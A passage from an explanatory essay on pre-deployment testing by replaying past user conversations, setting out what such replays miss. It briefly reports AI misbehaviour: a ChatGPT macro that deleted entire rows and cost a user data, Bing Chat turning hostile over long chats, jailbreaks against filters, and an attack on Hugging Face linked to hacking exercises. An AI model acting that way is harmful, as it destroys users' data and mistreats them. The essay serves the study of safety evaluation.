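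A small simulation may be enough to find common faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in batches of 100 simulated sessions, each batch taking less than ten minutes. These tests caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to interpret tool calls. But Nubank's simulation uses imitations of any tools that change data, so it can't reveal faults in the bank's real systems.

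### What replayed users do not do

A replay ends with the new model's reply, so no user reacts to it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI judges to find real ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The user ran it, lost the data and complained. A grader reading the same macro in a replay might well have thought it was fine, because the request was ambiguous and the replay wouldn't have included the complaint.

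In a replay of a long conversation, the old model wrote all the earlier replies. If it stayed polite for 20 turns, the new model starts with 20 polite turns to imitate. A model that tends to become hostile over a long conversation, as Bing Chat did, would be less likely to become hostile in the replay. In early experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates, but those estimates covered behaviors it was already tracking.

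People also change what they ask for when a model improves. Old conversations contain tasks users thought the old model could do, and old agent sessions may end where the old agent gave up. Replaying them would have been a poor way to preview OpenAI's more persistent long-running model. Changes in what people asked caused fairly small errors between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same after a sudden jump in abilities.

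Attackers adapt even faster. A replay can show whether old jailbreaks work on the new model, but not which new ones people would devise. Anthropic's replay of old attacks on its redesigned filters had the same limitation.

Some situations are missing from the sample. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face arose from extremely difficult hacking exercises, which would hardly resemble employees' everyday coding tasks. OpenAI later built a separate test around such exercises.

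### Who has conversations to replay

Deployment Simulation needs fewer new users because it replays earlier conversations with millions of existing ones. Even OpenAI can replay only some of these conversations. For its ChatGPT forecasts, it used conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all use by business customers or by programs that call its models directly. People may well choose temporary chats for the private problems that a developer most needs to handle well.

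A developer can replay only the conversations it has kept. If a bank has a zero data retention agreement, the developer has no prompts from the bank's employees, even if many of them use the model.

Replay works less well for a new kind of product, because records from older products may not show how people will use it. Microsoft could have replayed ordinary Bing searches before launching Bing Chat, but those searches would not have resembled a two-hour argument with a chatbot. Google could not have found the fault in Buzz by replaying emails either, because the harm depended on who saw a list of contacts that had never been public before.

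If a company keeps its models internal, it can replay only its employees' work. That may help it forecast further use by the same employees, but the sample will leave out the kinds of people and tasks not found at the company. Replay may also miss what employees will encounter later, as Anthropic learned after replaying a week of prompts to Mythos Preview.

A new chatbot developer could start with WildChat and replace it with its own conversations as it gains users. A new agent developer would need a public collection of long, realistic tasks, which Sheahan and Carroll want the industry to build. Until one exists, the best forecasts can be made by the companies with the most users, many of whom they gained by releasing earlier models without such forecasts.
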